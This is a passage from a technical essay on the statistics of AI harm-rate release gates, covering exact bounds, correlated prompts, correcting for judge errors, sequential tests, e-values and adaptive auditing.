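NIST acknowledges that the extra precision depends on extra assumptions. At 83% accuracy, there are many failures to check them against, but a harm test may produce almost none. If μ = −9 and σ = 3, the median prompt has a harm rate of about 0.01%, but the average is 0.56%, and about two-thirds of that average comes from the worst 2% of prompts. A tester with few failures can't check whether the normal distribution describes those prompts correctly. If the test produces no failures, the tester also can't tell a low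 μ from a large σ, so a gate would still need the exact bound based on prompts.

### Four of 328 prompts

A published count of harmful responses supports few conclusions without details of the test design. Anthropic tested Claude 2, released in July 2023, on 328 harmful prompts, including common jailbreaks found online, and judged four responses harmful, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*. The observed rate is 1.2%. If the prompts were independent draws from some population, the exact one-sided 95% bounds on the share of that population whose responses would be judged harmful are 0.42% and 2.8%. These bounds fall on either side of a 1% limit, so the test would not settle whether the model clears it.

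Gizmodo's account doesn't give the number of responses per prompt. If Anthropic sampled one, the same bounds apply to the harm rate per response. If it sampled five, there were 1,640 responses, and the four flagged prompts could have produced between four (0.24%) and 20 (1.2%) harmful ones. A tester who counted four harmful responses and treated all 1,640 as independent would calculate an upper bound of 0.56% and pass the model. Without any assumption about correlation, the upper bound is still 2.8%, because there are still only 328 prompts.

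Even that figure depends on how Anthropic chose the prompts. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), describes an automated test on a "large representative set of harmful prompts" with regular manual checks, but doesn't say what population the set represents. If the set contained 20 jailbreaks and all four failures involved the same one, the tester would have seen one successful jailbreak out of 20, for which the upper bound is 22%. The count also can't show whether the model met a limit in any one harm category.

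### New prompts or repeated samples?

For a fixed number of responses, the effective sample size is largest when each prompt is sampled once (m = 1), so the tester should do this if a new prompt takes no more resources than another response to an old one. In Anglin's example of 400 texts, with ρ = 0.1 and a true rate of 90%, the 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate with ten texts per person, and 9.3 points with 50.

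New prompts often cost more, especially if experts write them. If a prompt costs A and each response costs R to generate and label, the number of samples per prompt that minimizes the variance for a given budget is

m = √[(A / R) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

Suppose a prompt costs $5, a response costs 5 cents, ρ is 0.3 and the budget is $5,000. The formula gives about 15 samples per prompt.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Effective sample size | Guaranteed bound after a clean run |
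|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 | 0.30% |
| 5 | 952 | 2,160 | 0.31% |
| 15 | 869 | 2,510 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 500 | 1,630 | 0.60% |

Taking five samples per prompt achieves most of the gain in precision but barely changes the guaranteed bound. Miller finds a similar pattern when prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes ρ one-third. Sampling each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and sampling it four times cuts it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds. When the tester of a harm gate expects few or no failures, adding new prompts is more worthwhile than the effective sample size suggests, because the guaranteed bound depends only on the number of prompts. The tester still needs at least two responses per prompt to estimate ρ, but only for a random subset of the prompts.

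*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten for deployment decisions, because a single sample misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. More samples help a developer identify which prompts are dangerous, but estimating an average harm rate doesn't require classifying each prompt correctly. A prompt that elicits harm 30% of the time will count as harmful in 30% of single-sample tests, so on average it contributes the right amount to the harm rate.

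The same paper found that models behaved most consistently at temperature zero, where the model picks the most likely next word at each step. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, because doing so changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In Miller's simplified example, where one word decides the outcome, a result with a probability under one-half never occurs at temperature zero. Model B's 20 bad prompts each elicited harm four times in ten, so by this reasoning the test would record no harmful responses at temperature zero. That result would apply only to users who also ran the model at temperature zero.

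A tester can also choose which prompt to sample next based on the results so far. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applied this method to the refusal rates of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The method can reduce the number of responses needed when the question concerns only those 100 prompts. To estimate an average harm rate from such data, the tester must calculate a rate for each prompt and weight the prompts equally, because the raw total overrepresents the prompts sampled most. There are still only 100 independent prompts, so even if no response were harmful, the guaranteed upper bound on the harm rate for new prompts would be 2.95%.

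## Errors made by the judge that labels responses

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. But the tester counts the responses that a judge flagged as harmful, and the judge sometimes flags a harmless response or misses a harmful one. When harm is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can flag many more harmless responses than harmful ones.

### False alarms and missed harms

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a harmless one. A response is harmful with probability p and harmless with probability 1 − p, so the share of responses that the judge flags is

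q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The table shows what the judge would flag, on average, in 12,000 responses.

| True harm rate | Harmful responses | Harms flagged | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.05% | 6 | 5.4 | 119.9 | 125.3 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 10.8 | 119.9 | 130.7 |
| 0.2% | 24 | 21.6 | 119.8 | 141.4 |

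At a harm rate of 0.1%, about 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms, so a tester who counted every flag as a harm would fail both a harmless model and one at a 0.1% limit. The number of flags also varies between tests, with a standard deviation of about 11, so chance alone can hide the difference between the two models.

Missed harms make a model look safer than it is. If a judge never raises false alarms but catches only half of all harms, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a flagged rate of 0.05%. The model then passes the zero-failure plan of 2,995 prompts 22% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if the judge caught every harm. To allow for missed harms, the tester can divide the upper bound on the flagged rate by the judge's true positive rate (TPR). A bound of 0.1% becomes 0.2% with this judge and 0.5% with one that catches a fifth of harms.

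*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges for software agents that carry out transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The defects were not safety violations, but a safety tester would also see a clean result if the judge missed every harm.

Percentage agreement with human labels, the usual measure of a judge's quality, hides both problems. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the judge in the table agrees with a perfect human labeler on 99.0% of responses, while a judge that never flags anything agrees on 99.9%.

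### Correcting the flagged rate

If the tester knows the TPR and FPR, solving the equation for p gives an estimate of the harm rate:

p̂ = (q̂ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where q̂ is the observed flagged rate. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both apply it to language-model judges.

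For the judge in the table, 131 flags in 12,000 responses give an estimated harm rate of 0.10%. If the judge's FPR is really 0.9%, the estimate rises to 0.22%, and if it is 1.1%, the estimate falls below zero. An uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR therefore makes the estimate useless for testing a limit of 0.1%.

Even when the tester knows both rates exactly, false alarms add random variation to the estimated harm rate. For a model with a true harm rate of 0.1%, the tester would need about 14 times as many responses with this judge as with a perfect one to get the same precision.

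Estimates of these rates can be imprecise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a human-labeled sample, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar ones, giving an estimated FPR of 3.2%. The paper sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate is below 3.2%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with an FPR from about 0.9% to 8%, so a corrected estimate of zero based on such a sample would be weak evidence that a model was harmless.

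### The test of Feng and colleagues

Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into a proof-of-safety test. They translate the limit into a flagged rate and then lower the cutoff to allow for errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. The procedure has five steps:

1. People label a random calibration set of responses. Suppose they find n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless ones.
2. The judge labels the same set. The share of the n₁ harmful responses that it flags is the estimated TPR, and the share of the n₀ harmless ones is the estimated FPR.
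3. The judge labels a much larger test set of n responses, which gives the flagged rate q̂.
4. The tester translates the limit L into the flagged rate expected of a model exactly at the limit, L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)L.
5. The model passes if q̂ is below the cutoff

L′ − 1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

The three terms under the square root are the variances from the test set, the estimated TPR and the estimated FPR. A small calibration set makes the last two terms larger, which lowers the cutoff and makes the test harder to pass. The method requires the TPR to exceed the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also notes for the equivalent Rogan-Gladen estimator.

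In their main simulation, Feng and colleagues used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They then tested small language models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and the chatbot Alpaca-7B, whose responses to risky prompts already had human safety labels. False passes stayed at or under about 5%. With a good judge, the test passed acceptable models much more often than one that used only the human labels. In a simulation where the judge had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 50%, the test did no better than human labels alone, and sometimes did worse.

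Their condition for the judge to be worth using, when both sets are large, is

(TPR − FPR)² > [L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

For a model with a harm rate of 10% and a limit of 25%, a judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% satisfies the condition, but one with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% doesn't. For a model with a harm rate of 0.05% and a limit of 0.1%, the judge in the table fails the condition, because the left side is 0.79 and the right side is about 20. With a TPR of 90%, the FPR would have to be under about 0.02% for the judge to help. As p approaches zero, the right side grows without bound, so a judge has to be more accurate to help with safer models.

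### How well does the guarantee hold for rare harms?

Feng and colleagues' main theorem bounds the false-pass probability by the error level plus a remainder, which shrinks with the square roots of n, n₁ and n₀. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but the remainder vanishes only when all three are large, and n₁ is usually tiny when harm is rare. They warn that their normal approximations may lose precision with very small calibration sets or rare failures, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future remedy.

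The remainder can be large. Suppose a judge never raises false alarms and catches 80% of harmful responses, the number of judge labels is unlimited, and the calibration set contains five harmful responses. The judge catches all five in 33% of such calibration sets. The test then estimates a TPR of 100% with no uncertainty and passes a model whose harm rate is exactly at the limit. With 20 harmful responses, the false-pass probability is still 7%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, people would have to label about 20,000 random responses to find 20 harmful ones.

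Having few harmless responses causes a similar problem. Feng and colleagues give four examples for the same hate-speech classifier and judge, each with a calibration set of 25 tweets. The estimated FPRs are 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. In the last example, the classifier's true error rate was 41%, well over the 30% limit, but the classifier passed because the high estimated FPR seemed to explain most of the flags. Feng and colleagues chose these examples to show the test disagreeing with human labels, so the spread isn't typical, but it shows how much an FPR estimated from so small a set can vary.

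### A limit of 0.1%

Now suppose the limit is 0.1% and the judge again has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The translated limit is

L′ = 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.001 = 0.01089

A model that never produces harm has a flagged rate of 1%, all of it false alarms. That rate is only 0.089 percentage points below the translated limit, so the allowance for uncertainty can be no larger than that gap.

If the number of judge labels is unlimited, the first variance term disappears. The second is multiplied by L², or one in a million, so it is negligible as long as the tester has a reasonable number of harmful examples. Only the uncertainty about the FPR remains. The estimated FPR is about equally likely to be too high or too low, so the harmless model has even odds of passing when the allowance equals the gap:

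1.645 × 0.999 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / n₀) = 0.00089

n₀ = 0.0099 × (1.645 × 0.999 / 0.00089)² ≈ 34,000

People would have to label about 34,000 harmless responses to give a perfectly safe model a 50% chance of passing, or about 77,000 for an 80% chance. With 1,000 labeled responses, the model would pass about 5% of the time, and only when the calibration sample happened to overstate the judge's false positive rate.

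If people label the model's responses directly, the zero-failure plan needs 2,995 labels, and a harmless model always passes. Using the judge takes more than ten times as much human labor.

The required number is roughly proportional to the FPR and inversely proportional to the square of the limit. Reducing the FPR to 0.1% lowers the number to about 3,300. Raising the limit to 1%, instead of reducing the FPR, lowers the number to about 330, close to the 299 labels that people would need without a judge. The method is more useful for higher limits and for models with moderate harm rates, like those in the experiments.

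### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines a few human labels with many judge labels, but it doesn't estimate the TPR and FPR. The tester starts with the harm rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it using the judge:

p̂ = h + λ × (q_all − q_sample)

Here h is the harm rate according to the human labels, q_all is the judge's flagged rate on the whole test set, and q_sample is its flagged rate on the sample that people labeled. If the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of the test set, the sample probably contains too many harms, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ is 1 in the original method, while a later version, PPI++, sets λ to the value that minimizes the estimate's variance. That value is close to zero for a poor judge.

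*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced PPI, compared the method with intervals that treated a model's predictions as true labels. Those intervals missed the true value in every application in the paper. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, PPI usually had more statistical power than their own test, especially with poor judges. They still prefer their test, partly because it uses the judge's true and false positive rates explicitly, which helps a tester choose a judge.

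PPI saves human labels only if the judge's labels are closely correlated with the human ones. With unlimited judge labels, it multiplies the value of each human label by up to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is that correlation. For a judge with constant error rates,

ρ² = (TPR − FPR)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the squared correlation between its labels and human labels (ρ²) is 0.80 at a harm rate of 10%. Each human label then gives as much precision as about five would without the judge. At a harm rate of 0.1%, ρ² is only 0.07, and using the judge is equivalent to having 8% more human labels.

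False passes are also a risk. In the version of PPI++ that Feng and colleagues write out, if people confirm no harms in the sample, the weight, the estimate and the standard error are all zero. The model then passes whatever the limit is, as it does with the textbook interval. With 100 human labels, this happens 90% of the time for a model with a harm rate of 0.1%. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) studies a related method that chooses which items people should label. It found that the method's intervals contained the true value far too rarely on one dataset of rare events.

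### The corrections in evalstats

Arawjo's evalstats package uses prediction-powered inference (PPI) to correct intervals and hypothesis tests for judge errors. It requires at least 50 judge-labeled items and 15 human labels per condition (for example, per model), and Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels. The tester has to choose the human-labeled items at random and must not tune the judge's prompt on them, because the correction would then underestimate the judge's errors.

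In Arawjo's simulations, the corrected tests kept the false positive rate near 5% under many kinds of judge bias. Without the correction, the rate didn't stay near 5%, even when the judge seemed reliable. In one case, it was about 37% although the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers often call a value that high "almost perfect". These tests looked for differences between conditions, so the 37% isn't the probability that a model over a harm limit would pass.

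Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge when ρ² is below 0.2. By that standard, the judge in the worked case is too poor to use at a harm rate of 0.1%, although it would be very good at a rate of 10%.

Thirty human labels are also often too few to reveal a judge's rare mistakes. This judge agrees with all 30 in 74% of samples. PPI then makes no correction, as if the judge were perfect, and evalstats doesn't yet guard against this. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items to each condition, one false alarm and one missed harm. PPI then no longer works as if the judge were perfect, but the added items can't be used to tell whether the FPR is 1% or 0.01%.

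### Human review of flagged responses

People can remove the false alarms by checking every response the judge flags. The FPR then affects only how much they have to read. Any remaining error comes from harms the judge missed, so the rate of confirmed harms is TPR × p.

Suppose the judge has caught 90 of 100 responses that people know to be harmful. The exact lower bound on its TPR is 82% at 97.5% confidence, which uses half of the 5% error level. If the test uses the other half, a model passes a harm-rate limit of 0.1% when about 4,480 responses yield no confirmed harm. At an FPR of 1%, people review only about 45 flagged responses, and a harmless model always passes.

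This method takes by far the least work of these, but it depends on the 100 known harmful responses being similar to the new model's. A model safe enough to pass produces few harmful responses, so most of the 100 will come from other models or be written by people for the test. If the new model's harmful responses are subtler, the judge may miss more of them, and the true harm rate could be over the limit even though reviewers confirm no harmful responses.

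The tester can check for missed harms by having people label a random sample of unflagged responses, but the sample has to be large. If all 300 responses in a sample are harmless, the tester can rule out only missed-harm rates above about 1%, which is ten times the limit. To avoid assuming a TPR, the tester could run 12,000 prompts, have people review all of the roughly 120 flagged responses, and split the error level between flagged and unflagged harms. If the reviewers find no harm in the flagged responses, the tester also needs about 5,300 unflagged responses that people have labeled, all of them harmless. That is more than the 2,995 labels needed without a judge, because the tester needs human labels to measure how many harms the judge missed.

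The table compares the methods when the model is harmless, the harm-rate limit is 0.1%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| Method | Human labels | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2,995 | None |
| Feng and colleagues' test | About 34,000, for even odds of passing | TPR and FPR are the same in the calibration and test sets |
| PPI, including evalstats | Little or no saving over human labels alone | None, if people label a random sample of the tested model's own responses |
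| Review of flags only | About 45, plus 100 known harmful responses | TPR is no lower for the tested model than for the known examples |
| Review of flags and a sample of the rest | About 5,400 | None |

### Does a judge stay equally accurate across models and categories?

Reusing one calibration set for several models or harm categories requires fewer human labels, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same across them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with two judges that graded two models' answers to math and biology questions. The table shows TPR − FPR, where a "positive" is a correct answer. The difference is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

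| Subject | Judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at grading one model's biology answers than the other's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but with a shared calibration set and Mistral Large as the judge, the Rogan-Gladen method estimated that it was 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49 points). PPI++, which used labels from each model's own answers, put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI++ to share calibration data between models turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimator, so it then needs the same assumption.

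These judges graded exam answers, but judges of harmful content also make frequent errors. In the hate-speech examples above, the judge flagged about 44% of the classifier's decisions as wrong, when 41% were. The flagged-rate equation gives an FPR of about 5% if the judge caught every wrong decision, and a higher FPR if it missed any. Even 5% is five times the rate assumed in the worked case.

A much smaller change can reverse the verdict when the gate's limit is low. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and a tester measures an FPR of 1% on an earlier model, but the judge's FPR on the new model is 0.9%. If the new model's true harm rate is 0.2%, the flagged rate is 1.078% and the corrected estimate is 0.088%. The model appears to be under the limit when its true rate is twice the limit, and labeling more responses doesn't correct the error.

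Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately on each model before sharing calibration data, and warns that finding no clear difference isn't enough to justify sharing. The tester would need nearly 150,000 human-labeled harmless responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 0.9%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

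## Stopping early, adding prompts and testing again

The fixed plans assume the tester picks one plan in advance and keeps to it. A tester who finds one harmful response in the first 299 may prefer to run more prompts instead of failing the model. A developer whose model fails will usually change it and ask for another test. If the tester allows extra prompts or repeat tests without adjusting the rule, a model over the limit gets extra chances to pass.

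### Three chances to pass

Suppose the limit is 1% and the tester runs 299 prompts, passing the model if no response is harmful. Otherwise, the tester extends the test to 473 prompts and allows one harmful response. If the model fails again, the tester extends it to 628 and allows two. Each of these is a valid plan with a 5% false-pass risk when used alone. Used in turn, they give a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% three ways to pass:

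1. It gives no harmful responses in the first 299, with probability 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495.
2. It gives one in the first 299 and none in the next 174, with probability 299 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² = 0.0260.
3. It gives two in the first 473, at least one of them in the first 299, and none in the last 155, with probability 96,577 × 0.01² × 0.99⁶²⁶ = 0.0179.

The 96,577 in the third line is the number of ways the two harmful responses can be placed with at least one in the first 299. Both are in the first 299 in 299 × 298 / 2 = 44,551 of these, and one is in the first 299 and the other in the next 174 in 299 × 174 = 52,026. Placements with both after the first 299 are left out because the model would already have passed.

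The three probabilities add up to 0.0934, so the model passes just over 9% of the time. A fourth look, at 773 prompts with three harmful responses allowed, raises this to 10.7%. Each look adds less than 5% because the looks share data, and many samples that would pass a later plan have already passed an earlier one.

The chance of wrongly passing a model keeps rising with more checks. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies comparing two groups that did not differ. A researcher who looked at the data 100 times and stopped at the first result significant at the 5% level would have reported a difference in 37.6% of studies. In theory, a tester who checks after every response and has unlimited prompts will eventually pass any model whose harm rate is exactly at the limit.

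Stopping early to fail a model carries no such risk. Under the plan that allows two harmful responses in 628, a third means the model fails regardless of the remaining responses, so the tester can stop there.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that lets the tester check after every response. It compares two specific harm rates, here 1% for an unsafe model and 0.1% for a safe one, by keeping a running likelihood ratio:

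probability of the responses so far at 0.1% / probability of the responses so far at 1%

The ratio starts at 1. Each harmless response multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or 1.0091, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. Under Wald's formulas for a 5% risk of each error, the tester passes the model when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and fails it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Between those values, the tester runs another prompt.

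If no responses are harmful, the ratio first exceeds 19 after 326 prompts. Each harmful response divides the ratio by ten, and offsetting that takes about 254 more harmless responses, since 1.0091²⁵⁴ is about ten. One harmful response isn't enough to fail a model, but a second fails it if fewer than 184 harmless responses have come before, and a third fails it if fewer than 438 have.

Counting the possible paths, as in the three-look example, gives the chance of passing and the average length of the test.

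| True harm rate | Model passes | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 326 |
| 0.1% | 97.7% | about 415 |
| 0.3% | 73% | about 540 |
| 0.5% | 38% | about 485 |
| 1% | 5.1% | about 250 |
| 2% | 0.1% | about 105 |

A fixed plan needs at least 628 prompts to hold both risks to 5% at these two rates. Wald's test needs about a third fewer on average for the safe model and 60% fewer for the unsafe one. Its false-pass risk is slightly over 5% because Wald's formulas are approximations. A cutoff of 19 guarantees a risk of at most 1/19, or 5.3%.

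The 5% risks apply to models at or beyond the two chosen rates, but not to models between them. A model at 0.5% is under the limit, but the test fails it 62% of the time. Tests also take longest for models between the two rates. At about 0.39%, the gains from harmless responses and the losses from harmful ones cancel out on average, so the ratio doesn't drift. At 0.3%, roughly one test in eight is still running after 837 prompts. A tester with a limited budget can set a maximum length and fail any model still undecided at that point, which can't increase the false-pass risk.

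### Group-sequential designs

Checking after every response is impractical when experts label responses in batches. Medical researchers developed group-sequential designs for a similar problem in clinical trials, where a committee reviews the results a few times. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) cites Pocock (1977) and O'Brien and Fleming (1979) as the classic methods for planned interim looks. Pocock's cutoffs are equally strict at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's are very strict at first and close to the ordinary cutoff at the end.

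Lan and DeMets generalized these methods in 1983 with error spending. The tester decides in advance how much of the 5% false-pass risk to use by each stage of the test. At each look at the results, the tester sets the cutoff so that the total probability of a false pass, at that look or any earlier one, stays within the amount allowed so far.

For three looks that allow zero, one and two harmful responses, the tester might allot a third of the 5% to each. The first look must then satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0167, which requires at least 408 prompts. Repeating the path calculation for the other two looks gives running totals of 548 and 672 prompts. A model at the limit now passes 5.0% of the time over all three looks, compared with 9.3% before.

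This plan passes a model with a harm rate of 0.1% about 97% of the time, the same as the fixed plan of 628 prompts. It can take up to 44 more prompts than the fixed plan, but it uses about 470 on average for such a model because most tests end at the first look.

Being very strict at early looks has little benefit when testing for rare harms. If the first look allows only a 0.5% chance of error, a model needs 528 clean responses to pass there, so even a nearly perfect model has to wait almost until the end. Allowing more error early suits a developer who expects no harmful responses. It is less suitable for a model close to the limit, which rarely passes early and then has less of the error allowance left for later looks.

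### E-values and betting

Group-sequential designs still require a schedule. A tester who reaches the last look and wants to add 200 prompts has already used up the allowed error probability. With an e-value, the tester can add them. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-value against the hypothesis that the harm rate is 1% or more. For a model at exactly 1%, the expected multiplier for the next response is

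0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.001/0.01) = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1

It is below 1 for a higher harm rate because the losing outcome is more common. The ratio therefore does not tend to grow for any model that should fail.

The usual explanation is a betting game in which a tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the model is unsafe. The tester gains 0.9% of the money in hand for each harmless response and loses 90% of it for each harmful one. If the claim is true, the game is fair or unfavorable, so the expected final sum is at most $1 whatever rule the tester uses for stopping. If the tester plans to quit on reaching $20, the probability of reaching $20, multiplied by $20, can't exceed $1, so that probability is at most 1/20. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the tester checks the total.

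The model therefore passes when the e-value reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error level. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value rule checked at the same 100 looks had a 2.2% false positive rate.

If no response is harmful, the money reaches 20 after 332 prompts, 33 more than the fixed plan of 299. The fixed plan is an extreme case of the same game, in which the tester bets on a harm rate of zero instead of 0.1%. Each harmless response then multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so it reaches 20 after 299 responses, but one harmful response loses all of it. With the 0.1% bet, the tester needs the 33 extra prompts but keeps 10% of the money after a harmful response.

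The next table gives the total number of prompts a model must be tested on to pass under each rule, for each number of harmful responses. Under Wald's test, a model can fail before reaching these totals.

| | Fixed plans | Three planned looks | Wald's test | E-value cutoff of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful responses | 299 | 408 | 326 | 332 |
| One | 473 | 548 | 581 | 587 |
| Two | 628 | 672 | 837 | 842 |
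| Highest false-pass probability | 5.0% for one plan, 9.3% if tried in turn | 5.0% | 5.1% | Just under 5% |

A model with a harm rate of 0.1% passes the e-value test within 332 prompts 72% of the time, within 587 prompts 90% of the time and within 842 prompts 96% of the time. The same model passes the fixed plan of 628 prompts 97% of the time. The fixed plan is therefore the better choice when the number of prompts is set in advance and can't be changed.

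The e-value becomes more useful when plans change. Suppose a tester has 331 harmless responses and one harmful one, which give an e-value of 2.0. If the budget grows, the tester can run another 255 prompts, even if nobody planned to, and the model passes if all 255 responses are harmless. But the tester can't run a fixed plan, see it fail and then switch to an e-value, because they must choose the bet before seeing the responses it applies to.

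The choice of bet also affects how close to the limit a model can be and still pass. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% gives about one harmful response in 200. If the tester bets on 0.1%, the 199 harmless responses multiply the money by about six and the harmful one divides it by ten, so over a long test the money usually shrinks and the model may never pass. Betting on 0.5% makes the stakes smaller. A model that gives no harmful responses then needs 595 prompts to pass, but each harmful response only halves the money and adds about 138 prompts. A model at 0.5% needs about 1,940 prompts on average to pass this test. The fixed plan uses almost the same number, 1,941, but passes such a model only 82% of the time. The sequential test would eventually pass it every time, though some tests would run far longer than average.

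All these methods also require the tester to run the prompts in random order. If a test set begins with 332 of its mildest prompts, an unsafe model could pass before it receives a dangerous one.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to every possible harm rate at once. The tester plays a separate betting game against each rate and rules out a rate when the money in its game reaches $20. The remaining rates form an interval, and with 95% probability the true rate stays inside it for the whole test. An ordinary 95% interval gives that guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance. Hait traces confidence sequences to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins.

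A tester who doesn't know which rates matter can spread the first dollar over many bets, for example by weighting them with the Jeffreys prior. That prior gave an unreliable upper bound in a Bayesian calculation, but here a poor choice of weights widens the interval without making it invalid. After 1,000 clean responses, the upper end is 0.70%, compared with 0.30% for the exact bound at a fixed sample size. Bringing the upper end under 1% takes 680 clean responses, about twice as many as the test that bets on 0.1% needs.

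That is a large drawback for a gate with one known limit. A confidence sequence makes more sense when several readers will check the same results against different limits, or when a developer wants to watch an estimate throughout a long test.

### Choosing which responses to label

Two papers from 2026 try to shorten sequential tests by choosing which questions to evaluate next. *CELEUS* (2026) deals with a large fixed pool of test items that are expensive to label. A small model predicts the tested model's score on each item, and the method tends to obtain true labels for the items where that prediction is most likely to be wrong. This selection would normally distort the average, so the method divides each correction to a prediction by the probability of having selected that item, then applies e-values to the corrected figures.

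The experiments measured accuracy on sentiment, general knowledge and news classification. The table shows the median number of labels needed for a 95% interval five percentage points wide.

| Benchmark | Items in the pool | Standard e-value method | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The savings of 54% to 62% apply only to labels, and the tested model still has to answer every item in the pool. In a separate simulation, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same data to group the items and to calculate the interval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. CELEUS intervals missed it 2.1% of the time.

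The guarantee assumes that the scores lie within known bounds and that the model was fixed before anyone drew the pool. Extending the result to new items also requires the items to be independent draws from the population, and it widens the interval by √(ln(2/α₂)/2N) on each side, where N is the pool size and α₂ is the part of the error level reserved for this step. With the paper's α₂ of 2.5% and a pool of 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's official set, this adds 1.35 percentage points. Even a model that never produced harm would then fail a 1% limit unless the pool had more than 21,910 prompts. A correction designed for rates near zero would help, but the published method is too imprecise for a low harm limit.

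*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' results to predict a new model's answers to the same questions. It builds confidence sequences for the new model's average accuracy, assuming that the model answers each question correctly with some fixed probability, independently of the others. They remain valid if the predictions are wrong, but they shrink more slowly, especially when the new model differs from the earlier ones.

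They report no overall figure for labels saved. In simulations with 500 questions and target widths of 5 to 15 percentage points, no selection rule was best in every case, and choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive. Elaborate rules can do worse because a question with a very small chance of selection needs a very large weight, which forces the tester to bet cautiously. The result also applies only to those 500 questions. For a harm gate, uniform random selection also keeps the ordinary binomial calculations valid.

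### Finding a failure versus bounding a rate

Red-team testers often choose each prompt based on the last response, without recording how likely each prompt was to be chosen. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that such a sample can't be used to test average performance. They instead test whether a failure mode exists, meaning a group of inputs on which the system's average score is below a threshold. In their experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of all inputs to count.

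Their method uses two betting games. The first is a bet against the claim that the system has no failure mode, and winning it shows that one exists. The second is a bet against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget of tests and stay on it. Winning this game means the system has passed this particular audit. The second game can't begin until the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failure mode before then.

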